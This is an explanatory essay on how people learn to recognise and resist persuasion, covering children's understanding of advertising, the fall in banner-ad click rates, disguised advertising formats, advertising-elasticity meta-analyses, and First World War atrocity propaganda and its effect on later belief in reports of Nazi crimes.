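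Ali, Blades and colleagues made up web pages, some with advertisements, and printed them out. Adults identified all 27 advertisements and never pointed to anything else. British six-year-olds found just over a quarter of them, eight-year-olds about half, and ten-year-olds about three quarters. Indonesian children of the same ages had used the web less but did about as well.

That result counts against the idea that children learn to spot web advertising mainly by using the web, since the British children should then have done better than the other group. Both groups might still have learned from something they had in common, such as television, shops or reading lessons. Reading probably helped, because the older children found advertisements easier to identify when they contained prices.

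Children can identify most television commercials by five or six, so at that age they are mature enough to tell advertisements from other material. Jingles, voiceovers and, in some countries, short announcements between programs and commercials help them do it. Web pages have none of these cues, and what children had learned from television carried over poorly.

Blades and colleagues studied how well children aged seven, nine and eleven in China understood and recognized advertising. All of the nine- and eleven-year-olds could explain what advertising in general was for, but they didn't always recognize it on a web page. Nearly half the reasons they gave for choosing an image were that they liked it or thought they had seen it before, though they couldn't have seen it because the researchers had made it up. Adults usually gave several reasons, such as the wording, the persuasive content or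 the contrast with the rest of the page. Children recognize television advertisements years before they understand them, but some children in this study understood advertising before they could recognize it on web pages.

Some evidence also suggests that children learn from feedback. In group discussions with Oates and colleagues, the youngest children were the most inclined to believe advertisements. Eight-year-olds were becoming critical, especially if a product had let them down, and by ten children tended to disbelieve advertisements in general. Toys suit this kind of learning because a child who gets one soon finds out whether it does what the commercial showed.

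Parents can speed up this learning. According to *The Development of Persuasion Knowledge*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, parents who explain persuasion tactics give their children a training ground. Clarke also mentions Martin's review of earlier studies, which suggested that children's understanding of advertising varies with their families' socioeconomic position. Maturation alone would not explain this variation, though families differ in many ways besides what they teach.

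Growing up seems to determine how early a child can use the idea that someone is trying to change their mind, while learning determines which messages the child applies it to. Adults already have the general idea, so they should need less time than children to recognize a new kind of advertising. Any adults over thirty in the web study had grown up without web advertising, yet they spotted every advertisement in the study. They had either learned to recognize web advertising as adults or carried the skill over from print.

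### Does understanding an advertisement weaken it?

Understanding a commercial helps children resist it only if it makes them want the toy less. Blades and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had shown that understanding protects children, though people often assume it does. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Robertson and Rossiter found in 1974 that children who understood advertising's purpose wanted advertised products less, but two later studies found no such link.

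Rozendaal and colleagues tested the assumption that understanding advertising protects children from its influence by surveying 296 Dutch children aged eight to twelve. They estimated how much advertising each child saw by asking how often the child watched six programs surrounded by many commercials. They also asked how often the child had wanted toys, food, computer games and other products after seeing them advertised. Children who saw more advertising wanted more, although exposure explained only 10 percent of the variation in desire. If understanding protects children, this link should be weaker among those who understand advertising.

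Neither recognizing commercials nor knowing that they aim to sell affected the link between children's exposure to advertising and their desire for the advertised products. Understanding that commercials also aim to persuade was associated with a weaker link among children aged ten to twelve but a stronger one among younger children. Rozendaal and colleagues suggest that following a commercial takes up all of a younger child's attention, leaving none for critical thoughts. Knowing more about advertising might then only help the child absorb the pitch.

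This result is interesting but fragile. The analysis included six tests of whether understanding altered the link, three of understanding on its own and three of understanding in combination with age, and only one passed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. If understanding had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. The measure of understanding was also crude. Children answered yes or no when asked whether each of three commercials wanted them to like the product, so a child who said yes to everything got a perfect score. And a survey can't show what caused what, since children who want more toys may also choose to watch more children's television.

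In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* (2016), researchers warned children about an advertisement before they saw it. A warning about its commercial intent did not reduce their desire for the product, but a warning that it was trying to manipulate them did. Studies of adults had found that warnings about commercial intent work too, because they remind adults of what they already know about advertising. The manipulation warning instead worked by making the children more skeptical of the advertisement.

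A few words from someone else can protect a child immediately, which supports the claim that defenses spread through communication. It is less clear whether the children learned to tell misleading advertisements from honest ones. A child who hears that an advertisement is manipulative may just dislike it, and would presumably dislike an honest one after the same warning. Experiments would need to include both kinds of advertisement to show whether children can tell them apart or distrust them all.

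There is more evidence on adults, but it has a similar weakness. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that persuasion knowledge mostly leads people to resist marketing or cope with it in other ways, and to judge it less favorably, though results vary considerably between studies. These results may partly reflect how researchers raise the subject, since many prompt participants to think only about a marketer's selfish motives. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared such prompts with balanced ones that also covered good motives. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, the two kinds of prompt affected skepticism differently.

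Adults can also fail to use what they know. Campbell and Kirmani, cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found that customers were less likely to apply their persuasion knowledge when a sales conversation demanded a lot of thought and the seller's motives were hidden. A busy adult in a shop may therefore be much like the eight-year-old watching a commercial, who has the right knowledge but no attention to spare for it.

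Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, conclude that researchers have demonstrated many effects of persuasion knowledge, mostly in traditional advertising, but have explained too few of them. They suggest drawing on theories that distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They also want the research to cover content marketing, in which companies place their message inside entertainment or information. Content marketing is a problem for the original model, in which people have to notice an attempt at persuasion before they can use their knowledge against it.

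Advertising that children don't notice may still influence them. Auty and Lewis showed some children aged six to twelve a film clip in which a family drank and talked about Pepsi, and showed others a clip from the same film without Pepsi. Those who had seen the Pepsi clip were more likely to choose Pepsi over Coca-Cola afterward. The researchers did not establish whether any of the children saw the scene as advertising, but it had none of the signs children use to recognize a commercial.

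Isaac and Calder think people may have some defense even against hidden persuasion, because they can respond to it through broad beliefs about how the media work. A child who believes that companies often pay to have their products in films doesn't need to spot each case. Such a general belief should carry over to new kinds of advertising better than knowledge of jingles and voiceovers. It would also make the child suspicious of products that no company had paid to include.

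## Banner ads and the falling response to advertising

Most adults who saw the first web advertisements in the 1990s had long known what advertising was for, but they had yet to learn where it would appear on a web page and what it would look like. The usual form was the banner, a rectangular picture that links to a page chosen by the advertiser. A banner's *click rate* is the number of clicks divided by the number of times websites display it. Banners are useful here because advertisers counted the response to them almost from the start.

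### From the first banner to one click in a thousand

In October 1994 HotWired, Wired magazine's online offshoot, ran a banner ad for the telephone company AT&T. According to Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, AT&T paid $30,000 for three months, and the banner linked to a collection of museum websites instead of a sales pitch. The founder of the agency that made the banner recalled 18 years later that 44 percent of viewers clicked on it at first. The investor Andrew Chen, in *The Law of Shitty Clickthroughs*, puts the rate at 78 percent, citing only a Twitter user.

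Neither number is a good baseline. Few people saw the banner, and at the time the agency counted displays by hand from website logs. The banner was also worded as a dare to click, and hardly any readers had seen a banner before. In 1996 Williamson reported an average of 2.8 percent for HotWired and 2.1 percent for banners generally, so a series that starts at 44 or 78 percent greatly exaggerates the fall.

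Estimates for the next few years also disagree. The web-usability researcher Jakob Nielsen put the click rate at 2 percent in 1995, 0.5 percent in October 1998 and 0.2 percent in May 2000. Business News' *Banner ad appeal is fading rapidly* (1999) reports the same drop from 2 to 0.5 percent, measured by the company Nielsen Media Research. But Drèze and Hussherr (2003), in *Internet Advertising*, report a fall from about 7 percent in 1996 to 0.7 percent in 2002, using figures from the advertising company DoubleClick. Internet News' *Study: Kids Click Banner Ads Most, Teens Least* gives 0.45 percent for June 2000, more than twice Jakob Nielsen's figure for the month before. Click rates can't have doubled in a month, so the two sources were probably counting different sites and advertisements.

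The last well-documented click-through rate is 0.10 percent, for the United States in 2009. Chaffey's *2025 update* (2024) reproduces it from DoubleClick, and SiliconANGLE's *New Research* (2011) gives a similar 0.09 percent. Chaffey also quotes 0.05 percent for all display formats at some point before 2015, after which Google stopped publishing the DoubleClick data. *What is a good CTR for display ads?* (2025), by the advertising vendor AI Digital, traces a widely quoted average of 0.46 percent to a 2018 study of Google Ads and finds no current public benchmark.

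| Date | Click rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 1994, AT&T banner only | 44% or 78% | Recollections |
| 1995 | 2% | Jakob Nielsen |
| 1996 | 2.1% or 7% | Williamson; Drèze and Hussherr |
| October 1998 | 0.5% | Jakob Nielsen |
| December 1999 | 0.5% | Nielsen Media Research |
| May 2000 | 0.2% | Jakob Nielsen |
| June 2000 | 0.45% | Internet News |
| 2002 | 0.7% | DoubleClick |
| 2009, United States | 0.10% | DoubleClick |
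| April 2011 | 0.09% | SiliconANGLE |

Between 1995 and October 1998, the click rate on banner ads halved about every 20 months, by Jakob Nielsen's figures. From then until 2009, it halved about every four and a half years. The response fell sharply well within one human generation, and many of the people who stopped clicking must have been adults when banners first appeared. One would expect a decline this fast if people learn their defenses.

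The response lag cannot be measured from this series, though. Even when the click rate was 2 percent, 98 displays in 100 got no click, and most of the people who ignored them may not have wanted the product.

### Novelty, avoidance and distrust

Some people click on a banner out of curiosity, which wears off. In 1996 DoubleClick found that the chance of a click fell from as much as 2.7 percent to below 1 percent by the fourth time someone saw the same banner. According to ClickZ's *Rethinking Low Frequency Caps*, this finding led many advertising planners to limit each person to three showings. MediaPost's *Banner Ads Become "Worn Out," Study Finds* describes a similar pattern across 35 popular sites in June 2000.

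This pattern can occur even if viewers don't become bored or learn anything. Suppose 5.4 percent of viewers want what a banner offers, and at each showing half of those who haven't yet clicked do so. If nobody clicks twice, the click rate is 2.7 percent at the first showing, 1.35 percent at the second and about 0.3 percent at the fourth.

Wear-out also affects one banner at a time. If it were the whole explanation, advertisers could have restored the original response with new banners, and the average would not have kept falling for years. Loss of curiosity about banners in general could have added to the early fall, but it must have happened soon after people had clicked on a few.

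A second possibility is that people learned where banners appear and stopped looking there. In 1998 Benway and Lane called this *banner blindness*. They asked experienced web users to find specific facts on a website and put the quickest route to some of those facts inside a banner. People had more trouble finding information through a banner than through a text link. In a second experiment, 55 of 71 participants could not afterward recognize banners that would have helped them. These users ignored useful messages along with useless ones, so their habit worked more like blanket distrust than case-by-case judgment.

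Drèze and Hussherr recruited 60 people on the street in Paris and got usable eye-tracking data from 49. The participants thought they were helping to test the design of a French web portal, and they searched for things like information about the Louvre or someone's phone number. Eight pages each contained a banner, and participants looked at about four of the eight banners on average. Earlier research had found that people looked at more than 90 percent of television commercials and 89 percent of small display ads in the Yellow Pages.

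Participants looked at banners less than at other parts of the page, even after the researchers accounted for size, position and content. They must have recognized many banners out of the corner of their eye, which was easy because most had the same shape, 468 pixels wide and 60 high. Fewer than half the participants remembered seeing any banner, and they were about as likely to "recognize" banners they hadn't been shown as banners they had.

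People may avoid certain locations on a page as well as certain shapes. *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people looking for information missed it more often in text advertisements on the right side of a page than in those at the top. People aren't born avoiding wide, flat rectangles or the right side of a screen, so they must have learned at least this part of the response.

It is harder to show when people learned to avoid banners. Drèze and Hussherr expected experienced users to avoid them more than beginners did, but found no significant difference, although experienced users looked at fewer parts of the page overall. The test was weak because it had only 49 participants and counted anyone who had been online at least 25 times as experienced. If people learn to skip banners in their first few sessions, many of the "beginners" would already have known how.

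Avoidance also depends on what people are trying to do. Simonetti and Bigne, in *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, had 100 people in Spain read a sports article with three banners between its paragraphs. They then saw the same page again and chose one link to click. The banners filled 10 percent of the content area. They took up 5.5 percent of viewing time while people were reading, but 11.9 percent while they were choosing a link.

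Everyone did the reading task first, so some of the difference may be because people had already read the article and had little else to look at. However, Simonetti and Bigne cite an earlier experiment by Resnick and Albert that found a smaller difference in the same direction, 4.4 percent against 6.6 percent, and no sign that task order mattered.

People seem to ignore banners when they have something better to do and look at them again when they don't, so "banner blindness" is a misleading term. Some of this doesn't depend on experience with banners, since a person absorbed in an article would probably ignore any unrelated picture beside it. But people have also learned which parts of the page they can safely ignore.

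A third possible mechanism is that people notice the banner, recognize an attempt to sell them something and think less of the advertiser. The Persuasion Knowledge Model describes this response, but there is less evidence for it here. In Wong's 2001 survey of 80 internet users, 80 percent viewed banners favorably, even though click rates had already collapsed. The main complaint in the research that SiliconANGLE describes was that banners distracted people from what they had come to see. Two online advertising companies commissioned that research, and people may not know why they don't click. Still, these answers suggest that people avoided banners mostly to save attention, and much less because they had caught the advertisers lying.

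Ignoring a banner may not protect people from its influence. In a survey of 807 web users, Drèze and Hussherr found that repeated banners improved people's memory and awareness of the brand. INFORMS's *O.R. STUDY FAULTS RELIANCE ON CLICK-THROUGH RATES TO ASSESS BANNER ADS* (2002) describes research by Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues, who found that people who saw more of an online store's banners were more likely to buy from it, even if they never clicked.

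### How clicks could fall without learning

Chen gives two reasons for falling click rates besides fading novelty. Competitors crowd into any form of advertising that works, and later audiences are less interested than early ones.

Showing people more banners can lower the click rate even if they click on just as many as before. Someone who clicks on two banners a month has a click rate of 2 percent if they see 100 banners, and 0.2 percent if they see 1,000. The published rates don't include the number of clicks per person, so they can't show how much of the fall came from websites displaying more advertising.

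Some banners also load where nobody sees them, such as at the bottom of a page the reader never scrolls down. AI Digital quotes a July 2026 report in which the measurement company Integral Ad Science classed only about two thirds of display ads as viewable. Unseen banners can't explain much of the decline in click rates. If websites had gone from showing every banner in view to showing two thirds of them, the click rate would have fallen by only a third, but it fell by 95 percent between 1995 and 2009.

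The population of web users changed too. In 1994 they were mostly artists, academics, technologists and hackers, according to Digiday, and they may have clicked on anything new. ClickZ's *The Ugly Truth About Click-Through Rate* reports that 84 percent of web users never click on banners. If, at the extreme, every early user was a potential clicker, the arrival of people who never click could have lowered the average click-through rate from 2 percent to 0.32 percent (16 percent of 2 percent) without anyone learning to ignore ads. That would explain most of the fall up to 2000, but not a further drop of two thirds.

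Surely not all early users clicked on banners, so the real effect was probably smaller. The learning explanation, by contrast, implies that newcomers clicked more than experienced users because they had not yet learned to avoid banners. If people were learning, the rapid growth in new web users in the late 1990s should have slowed the decline.

Click rates by age provide only limited evidence. Internet News reported that in June 2000 children clicked on 0.87 percent of banners, nearly twice the average of 0.45 percent, while teenagers clicked much less than average. Children's higher rate fits their poor understanding of advertising and their difficulty in spotting it on web pages. But understanding of advertising alone doesn't explain why teenagers clicked less than adults. Perhaps teenagers had more experience of the web, or the banners promoted things they couldn't buy.

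Poor targeting could also have contributed. HotWired's first advertisements were built into its pages for an audience it knew well, whereas later advertisers often bought space across many sites through networks. Many advertisers also stopped trying to get clicks. According to Internet News' *Study: Online Ads Focus on Building Brand, Not Clickthroughs*, companies in entertainment, retail, cars and travel used most of their online ads to promote their brands.

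People haven't learned to ignore all online advertising, and they still click on ads that match what they are looking for. AI Digital cites an analysis of more than 13,000 American search advertising campaigns that found an average click rate of 6.64 percent in the year to March 2026, about 66 times the American banner rate of 2009. The difference may arise because people notice which ads are useful, or just because someone searching for a plumber already wants to hire one.

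More than one of these explanations may be true. The eye-tracking studies show that people avoid looking at banners, and the link between this avoidance and the banners' shape and location shows that some of it is learned. How much of the fall in clicks it caused is unknown, because average click rates alone cannot separate its effect from those of the growth in advertising and the changing audience.

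### Advertisements that look like something else

Advertisers could regain attention by making advertisements look like things that people had not learned to ignore. *Banner Blindness* (Jakob Nielsen, 2007) describes banners that imitated a dialog box, the small window in which a computer displays a warning, with fake OK and Cancel buttons and messages such as "Your Internet Connection Is Not Optimized". Clicking the close button took people to the advertiser's site. Nielsen found in 1997 that these fakes got many more clicks than ordinary banners, which people had already begun to ignore. He kept the result to himself for ten years because he thought it rewarded unethical design.

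Unlike an ordinary banner, the fake dialog box is clearly manipulation, because it depends on people not realizing it is an advertisement. It also shows how poorly resistance to one form of advertising can carry over to another. A habit of skipping advertisements doesn't protect people from one that looks like a message from their own computer, which they have good reason to read.

The same article reports a less crude version of the trick, in which people looked at an advertisement more the more it resembled the site, especially the section around it. Jakob Nielsen objected that such advertisements broke the rule that readers should be able to tell journalism from advertising. Advertisements styled as articles or posts, known as *native advertising*, are now common, and Simonetti and Bigne cite evidence that they perform better than ordinary banners.

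Figures from Facebook are consistent with this. Chaffey quotes data on one company's North American clients in early 2020, when the median click rate was 1.11 percent for ads in the news feed and 0.16 percent for ads on the right side of the page. Ads in the feed look like posts, but they also appear where people are reading, and we can't tell from these figures which matters more.

The eye-tracking results mainly concern whether people remember an advertisement, not whether they identify it as advertising. Simonetti and Bigne's banners did not imitate articles, but readers had to scroll past them, and 93 percent looked at all three while reading. Most participants recognized two of the three banners both a day and a week later. Earlier studies, most of which tested people soon after seeing the banners, had found that people recognized between 20 and 65 percent of them. Moving advertisements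 into the text therefore undid much of the protection that people got from avoiding the edges of the page.

It is less clear how well readers recognize article-style advertisements. Jakob Nielsen's measurements show that people looked at them more than at ordinary banners, which suggests that they did not identify them at a glance the way they did banners. Some readers may have realized after a sentence or two that they were reading an advertisement, in which case they would have lost a little time but could still judge its claims. Readers who never realized this would have trusted the advertiser as if it were a journalist.

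People adapt to new placements as well. A phone screen is too small for people to ignore one side of it, so they scroll until the advertisement is near the edge. This takes more effort than ignoring a fixed location, and it works only if they recognize the advertisement first.

### Did advertising become less effective at selling?

The usual measure of how well advertising produces sales is *advertising elasticity*, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1 percent change in advertising. If the elasticity is 0.2, a company that advertises 10 percent more sells 2 percent more.

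Published averages seem to suggest that people became harder to persuade. In a 1984 meta-analysis, Assmus, Farley and Lehmann found an average short-term advertising elasticity of 0.22. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, found an average of only 0.12 across 872 estimates. In a 2009 version of the paper, they called the average "relatively stable" between 1964 and 2004, but in the published version they reported that advertising had become less effective.

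*Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) shows how much these averages depend on the method. It collected 538 estimates from 40 studies. The simple average of the short-term estimates was 0.09, close to earlier results. Giving more weight to the more precise estimates reduced this to 0.02 with one standard method and 0.004 with another. Also correcting for selective publication reduced it to 0.0008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

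The last correction works as follows. Small studies give imprecise estimates, which are statistically significant only if they are large. If researchers tend to publish significant results, the least precise published studies will report the largest effects. Korkames and colleagues therefore fit a line,

estimate = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × standard error,

where the standard error measures imprecision. The value *b*<sub>0</sub> is what a perfectly precise study should find. Without selective publication, *b*<sub>1</sub> should be about zero, but in their main models it was at least 1.42. Multiplied by the average standard error of 0.053, this means that selective publication added about 0.08 to the typical estimate, nearly all of the 0.09 in the simple average.

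These results don't show that advertising does nothing. Korkames and colleagues prefer estimates for particular circumstances, which mostly run from 0.003 to 0.10. Their long-term average is 0.03, though that too is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also note that the data mostly describe small changes in advertising by companies that already advertise about as much as is worthwhile. A company that stopped altogether might lose far more. But MSI's *How Well Do TV Ads Really Work?* also reports that television advertising works less well than the published literature suggests.

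Since the simple average and the 0.0008 come from the same data, a change of method alone can lower the estimate a hundredfold. The fall from 0.22 to 0.12 between the two older meta-analyses is therefore poor evidence that consumers changed. Korkames and colleagues looked for a trend in the underlying studies and found that elasticities had, if anything, risen by 0.00004 a year. They put the rise over 50 years at 0.02, but 50 times the yearly figure is only 0.002, which is negligible.

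They also found the highest elasticities for internet advertising, the newest kind. This could be consistent with the fall in banner clicks, because the category is broader than banners and people can buy a product without having clicked on its advertisement. The finding is unstable, however, because internet advertising dropped out of their preferred model when they enlarged the sample to 1,096 estimates, partly by adding estimates for whole product categories.

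The elasticities therefore provide no good evidence that people learned to resist advertising in general. They don't rule it out either, because people could have learned to discount each approach about as fast as advertisers found new ones, leaving the average roughly unchanged. The average is also so close to zero that it would be hard to detect a change even if it halved. To test whether resistance had grown, researchers would have to show the same kind of advertisement to comparable groups of people years apart and measure what they bought.

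## First World War propaganda and the distrust that followed

Unlike most people who learned to skip banner ads, readers of First World War propaganda had to decide whether they were being lied to, and many found out the truth only years after the war ended. The tactic was the atrocity story, an account of enemy cruelty that a government or newspaper spreads to stir up anger and win recruits or allies. It is a hard tactic to learn about because many of the stories that Allied newspapers printed about German troops were true.

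### True stories and false ones

Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, and news of massacres followed within days. On August 23 the London magazine Punch printed a cartoon of a German soldier standing proudly over the corpses of a woman and a child, as the historian Steffen Bruendel recounts in *Othering/Atrocity Propaganda* (1914-1918-online, 2014). Britain did not yet have conscription, so its government had a strong interest in stories that made men volunteer.

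The prime minister ordered an inquiry that September, according to the Western Front Association's *The truth about German atrocities*. James Bryce, a historian and former ambassador to the United States, chaired the inquiry. The Bryce Report came out on May 12, 1915, days after a German submarine sank the passenger liner Lusitania. It concluded that German troops had carried out "deliberate and systematically organised massacres" of Belgian civilians. The Willa Cather Foundation's *The Bryce Committee* notes that the committee had left out many of the most lurid accounts. Even so, the report did much to turn foreign opinion against Germany, especially in the United States, according to History Ireland's *James Bryce and the politics of inhumanity*.

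Historians disagree about how reliable it was. Bruendel thinks it only looked like a scientific analysis and confirmed even the most brutal rumors. Alan Kramer, in 1914-1918-online's *Atrocities*, writes that most of the official Allied reports were right about the kind of violence German troops had committed and roughly how much. Both could be correct, since a report can be right about the massacres and still repeat false details. Other propaganda went further, with stories of German soldiers cutting off children's hands and crucifying a Canadian, both of which Kramer counts among the inventions and exaggerations.

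The most notorious false story claimed that the Germans had a factory for processing human corpses, supposedly to make soap. A minister later told Parliament that it first appeared on April 10, 1917, in a Berlin newspaper and two Belgian ones (Hansard, 1925). British newspapers reprinted it as the first German admission of the practice. Germany replied that the disputed word, *Kadaver*, meant an animal carcass. But the War Office found German dictionaries and anatomy books that used the word for human bodies, and it had a captured German army order about delivering bodies to the establishments in the Berlin article, so officials saw no reason to disbelieve the story.

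The real massacres also made the false story easier to believe. Bruendel quotes the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, who said in 1917 that "in view of the many atrocities committed by the Germans" he saw no reason to doubt even far-fetched reports.

German denials did little to correct this. The German government called the corpse story "loathsome and ridiculous", according to *The corpse factory and the birth of fake news*. But in October 1914, after German troops had killed thousands of civilians, 93 well-known German scholars and artists had declared that German soldiers always behaved chivalrously. Germans denied true charges as firmly as false ones, so a foreign reader could learn very little from a denial.

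Some people were skeptical from the start. History News Network reports that American journalists with the German army denied the atrocity stories at the time. They had better access than newspaper readers in London, but they could not rule out massacres on roads they had not traveled.

### More than eight years to a disavowal

An attentive reader might have become suspicious in 1921, when a German court in Leipzig began trying people the Allies had accused of war crimes. Bruendel points out that none of the cases dealt with severed hands or the other main themes of Allied propaganda. But people would have noticed this only if they had looked for the missing charges.

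The corpse story drew much more attention in October 1925, when John Charteris, a Conservative politician who had been a senior British intelligence officer during the war, gave his own account of how it began. According to the Manawatu Herald's *Famous War Tale* (1925), he had two photographs, one of dead horses on their way to a fertilizer factory and one of dead soldiers on their way to burial. He put the horses' caption, "Cadaver", on the picture of the soldiers and sent it to Chinese newspapers. This account is hard to reconcile with the War Office's version, in which the story started in Berlin and Belgian newspapers, but it still caused a stir. The Hokitika Guardian (1925) quoted a call for Britain to apologize to Germany, but also a tank officer who was sure he had seen the corpse factory in 1918.

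On November 24 a member of Parliament, Joseph Kenworthy, asked the war secretary to disavow the story "in view of Locarno and other things". Locarno was the Swiss town where Britain, Germany and other powers had just negotiated agreements to secure peace in western Europe. The war secretary refused, saying that further questions served no public interest. Eight days later the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the Commons that he accepted the German chancellor's word that the story had never had any foundation.

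More than eight and a half years had passed since the story first appeared, and more than eleven since the first atrocity stories of the war. These figures give only a rough idea of the response lag, because nobody polled the public in the 1920s and we can't tell when half of the people who had heard the stories stopped believing them. Some people never believed them, and the tank officer still believed one after the general's confession.

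Exposing the story took most of a decade, but news of the exposure could cross the world in a day. *Corpse Factory* (1925), in New Zealand's Evening Star, carried Chamberlain's statement on December 3, the same day it arrived by cable. The British government was best placed to correct the story but had no reason to do so until it wanted better relations with Germany. Readers couldn't check for themselves, since someone in London or New York couldn't go behind the German lines to look for a factory.

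Two books then gave the public different kinds of knowledge. In a 1927 study, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell treated wartime propaganda as a third front beside the military and economic ones. He argued that its success depends on favorable conditions as well as skillful methods. In *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928), the Labour politician Arthur Ponsonby attacked individual lies. *100 years of Fake News* (Clarke, 2017) recounts that he accused the British government and its friends in the press of having "encouraged and connived" in spreading the corpse story. Ponsonby's readers would recognize the same lie if it came back. Lasswell's kind of analysis should be more useful against new stories, because it deals with methods that propagandists could reuse.

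In Germany, nationalists used the exposures in their own propaganda. According to Bruendel, the exposures strengthened the "stab in the back" myth, which blamed Germany's defeat on civilians at home instead of the army. Conservatives claimed that Allied propaganda had duped the socialists and liberals into laying down arms. Erich Ludendorff, a wartime military leader, promoted this version, which drew attention away from his own failures.

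### The seven devices

Americans also tried to teach students to resist propaganda. In 1937 Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught education at Columbia University, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with $10,000 from the department-store owner Edward Filene, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its founders were responding to fascism and American demagogues as well as to the First World War.

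The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) argues that people fall for propaganda mainly "because we don't recognize it when we see it". It lists seven common devices, which Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, describes as follows:

- *Name calling* attaches a hated label, such as "heretic" or "communist", to a person or idea.
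- *Glittering generalities* link a program to words that people approve of, such as "freedom" or "honor".
- *Transfer* borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as the nation or a religion.
- *Testimonial* connects an idea to a person or organization that the audience favors.
- *Plain folks* is the claim of a powerful person to be just like everyone else.
- *Card stacking* plays up the convenient facts and distorts or leaves out the rest.
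- *Band wagon* urges people to do something because everybody else is doing it.

The list spread fast. A bulletin for educators, Education by Radio (1937), passed it on before the end of the year. The institute's newsletter had 5,900 subscriptions after one year, according to SourceWatch's *Institute for Propaganda Analysis*. Sproule cites an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the institute's approach within a few years. Students at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". An institute board member praised the list for putting complicated fallacies into terms a 14-year-old could understand.

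The teaching reached a million children, but Sproule reports that experimenters soon found that knowing propaganda's devices did not reliably stop it from changing people's attitudes.

The list itself is also flawed, because the devices are mostly features of how a message is worded, and honest people use them too. An accurate account of the massacres in Belgium might call the killers barbarians (name calling), appeal to civilization (glittering generalities) and carry the name of a respected historian like Bryce (testimonial). Only card stacking has much to do with whether the message is true, and a reader has to know which facts are missing to detect it. A pupil who rejected every message that used a device would therefore reject true reports along with false ones.

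The institute knew about this danger. It told readers to judge separately whether a piece of propaganda served a good purpose or a harmful one, and had students examine where their own opinions came from. This did not satisfy critics such as the columnist Max Lerner, who complained as war approached that the institute was producing a "nation of amateur detectives" whose universal skepticism helped Hitler. Lerner wanted Americans to take a stand against Germany, and he offered no measurement of how skeptical they had become. By 1942 the institute had closed, and Sproule reports that schools had moved on to logic exercises with nonpolitical or made-up examples.

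The institute was not neutral either. *Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) quotes letters showing that Filene wanted real propaganda against business interests and threatened to give less money if the project became merely "scientific". The institute told the public that its method resembled science, but it defined good propaganda by its own progressive idea of democracy. People who learn a defense from someone else also have to judge that person's motives.

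### When the reports were true

German troops did commit atrocities in 1914, and anyone who concluded in 1928 that the Allies had invented them was badly wrong. By Kramer's count, the troops intentionally executed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France from August to October. In the Belgian town of Dinant they killed 674 people, a tenth of the population. Bruendel notes that critics have questioned the figures that Kramer and his fellow historian John Horne published, partly because many civilians died in military action that didn't necessarily break international law. That dispute is mostly about how to classify the deaths, and it doesn't show that the massacres were invented.

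This distrust did more serious harm in the Second World War. In early 1943, after Allied leaders had publicly confirmed the killing of two million Jews, Gallup asked Americans about it. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Policy During WWII* gives the question as "It is said that two million Jews have been killed in Europe since the ..." Only 47 percent thought it was true, while 29 percent called it a rumor and 24 percent had no opinion.

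The question's phrases "it is said" and "just a rumor" may have encouraged doubt. The question also offered no answer for people who believed in mass killings but not in the number. By late 1944, about three quarters of Americans believed the stories of German mass murder (Gallup, 1944, *Three out of every four Americans think mass murder stories by Germans are true*), but far fewer grasped the scale. *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* (Greene and Newport, 2018) reports that in November 1944 just under a quarter of those who answered thought the Germans had murdered more than a million people in concentration camps, and 36 percent thought the number was 100,000 or fewer. The Nazis and their collaborators had by then murdered well over five million Jews.

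The historian Deborah Lipstadt considers the memory of the First World War the most critical barrier to believing later reports of German crimes, according to History in the Margins' *Beyond Belief*. The journalist William Shirer called the resulting attitude "supercynicism and superskepticism". Some reports from Poland claimed that the Germans were making commercial use of their victims' corpses, which must have reminded older editors of the corpse factory. Balfour had reasoned in 1917 that the Germans' real crimes made that false story credible, but a quarter of a century later its falsehood led people to doubt reports of crimes that were real.

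This skepticism was easier to defend before the United States entered the Second World War. Greene and Newport report that even in 1941, about four in ten Americans thought entering the First World War had been a mistake. To them, another false atrocity story could lead to another needless war. By 1943 the country was already fighting, so that risk had gone, but people could easily have kept doubting such stories out of habit.

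Other causes contributed to the disbelief. The Nazis tried to keep the killing secret. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes how they staged an inspection of a ghetto and told the prisoners what to say, but that visit was in June 1944, too late to explain the answers of early 1943. Newspapers sometimes gave the news little prominence. One printed *Million Jews Slain in Poland* (1943) on page 5, and readers could reasonably have concluded from this that the editors doubted it. If those editors remembered the earlier hoax, their doubts would have reached readers too young to remember it.

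Prejudice may also explain the disbelief. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Considerable Prejudice Against Jews in America Disclosed by National Poll* (1945) describes a 1943 survey in which 14 percent of Americans named Jews when asked which groups might harm the country unless "curbed". But people can dislike a group and still believe that others are killing its members. In November 1938, 94 percent of Americans told Gallup that they disapproved of the Nazi treatment of Jews, but 72 percent opposed letting more Jewish exiles into the country. Prejudice probably reduced Americans' willingness to help Jews more than it reduced their belief that Jews were being killed.

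The strangeness of the news is the hardest cause to separate from learned distrust. Mercier's theory of open vigilance implies that many people would have doubted the murder of millions even if they had never heard the corpse factory story. Comparing people who remembered the earlier propaganda with people too young to remember it could test this, but the published poll results don't separate the two groups. Lipstadt's explanation is most convincing for editors and officials, who had lived through the earlier deception and decided what others would read.

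### Propaganda where people could not compare notes

Britons and Americans could question ministers and publish exposés, but a German who did the same under the Nazis risked prison or worse. In terms of the word-of-mouth model, each German who saw through the propaganda could safely tell very few others.

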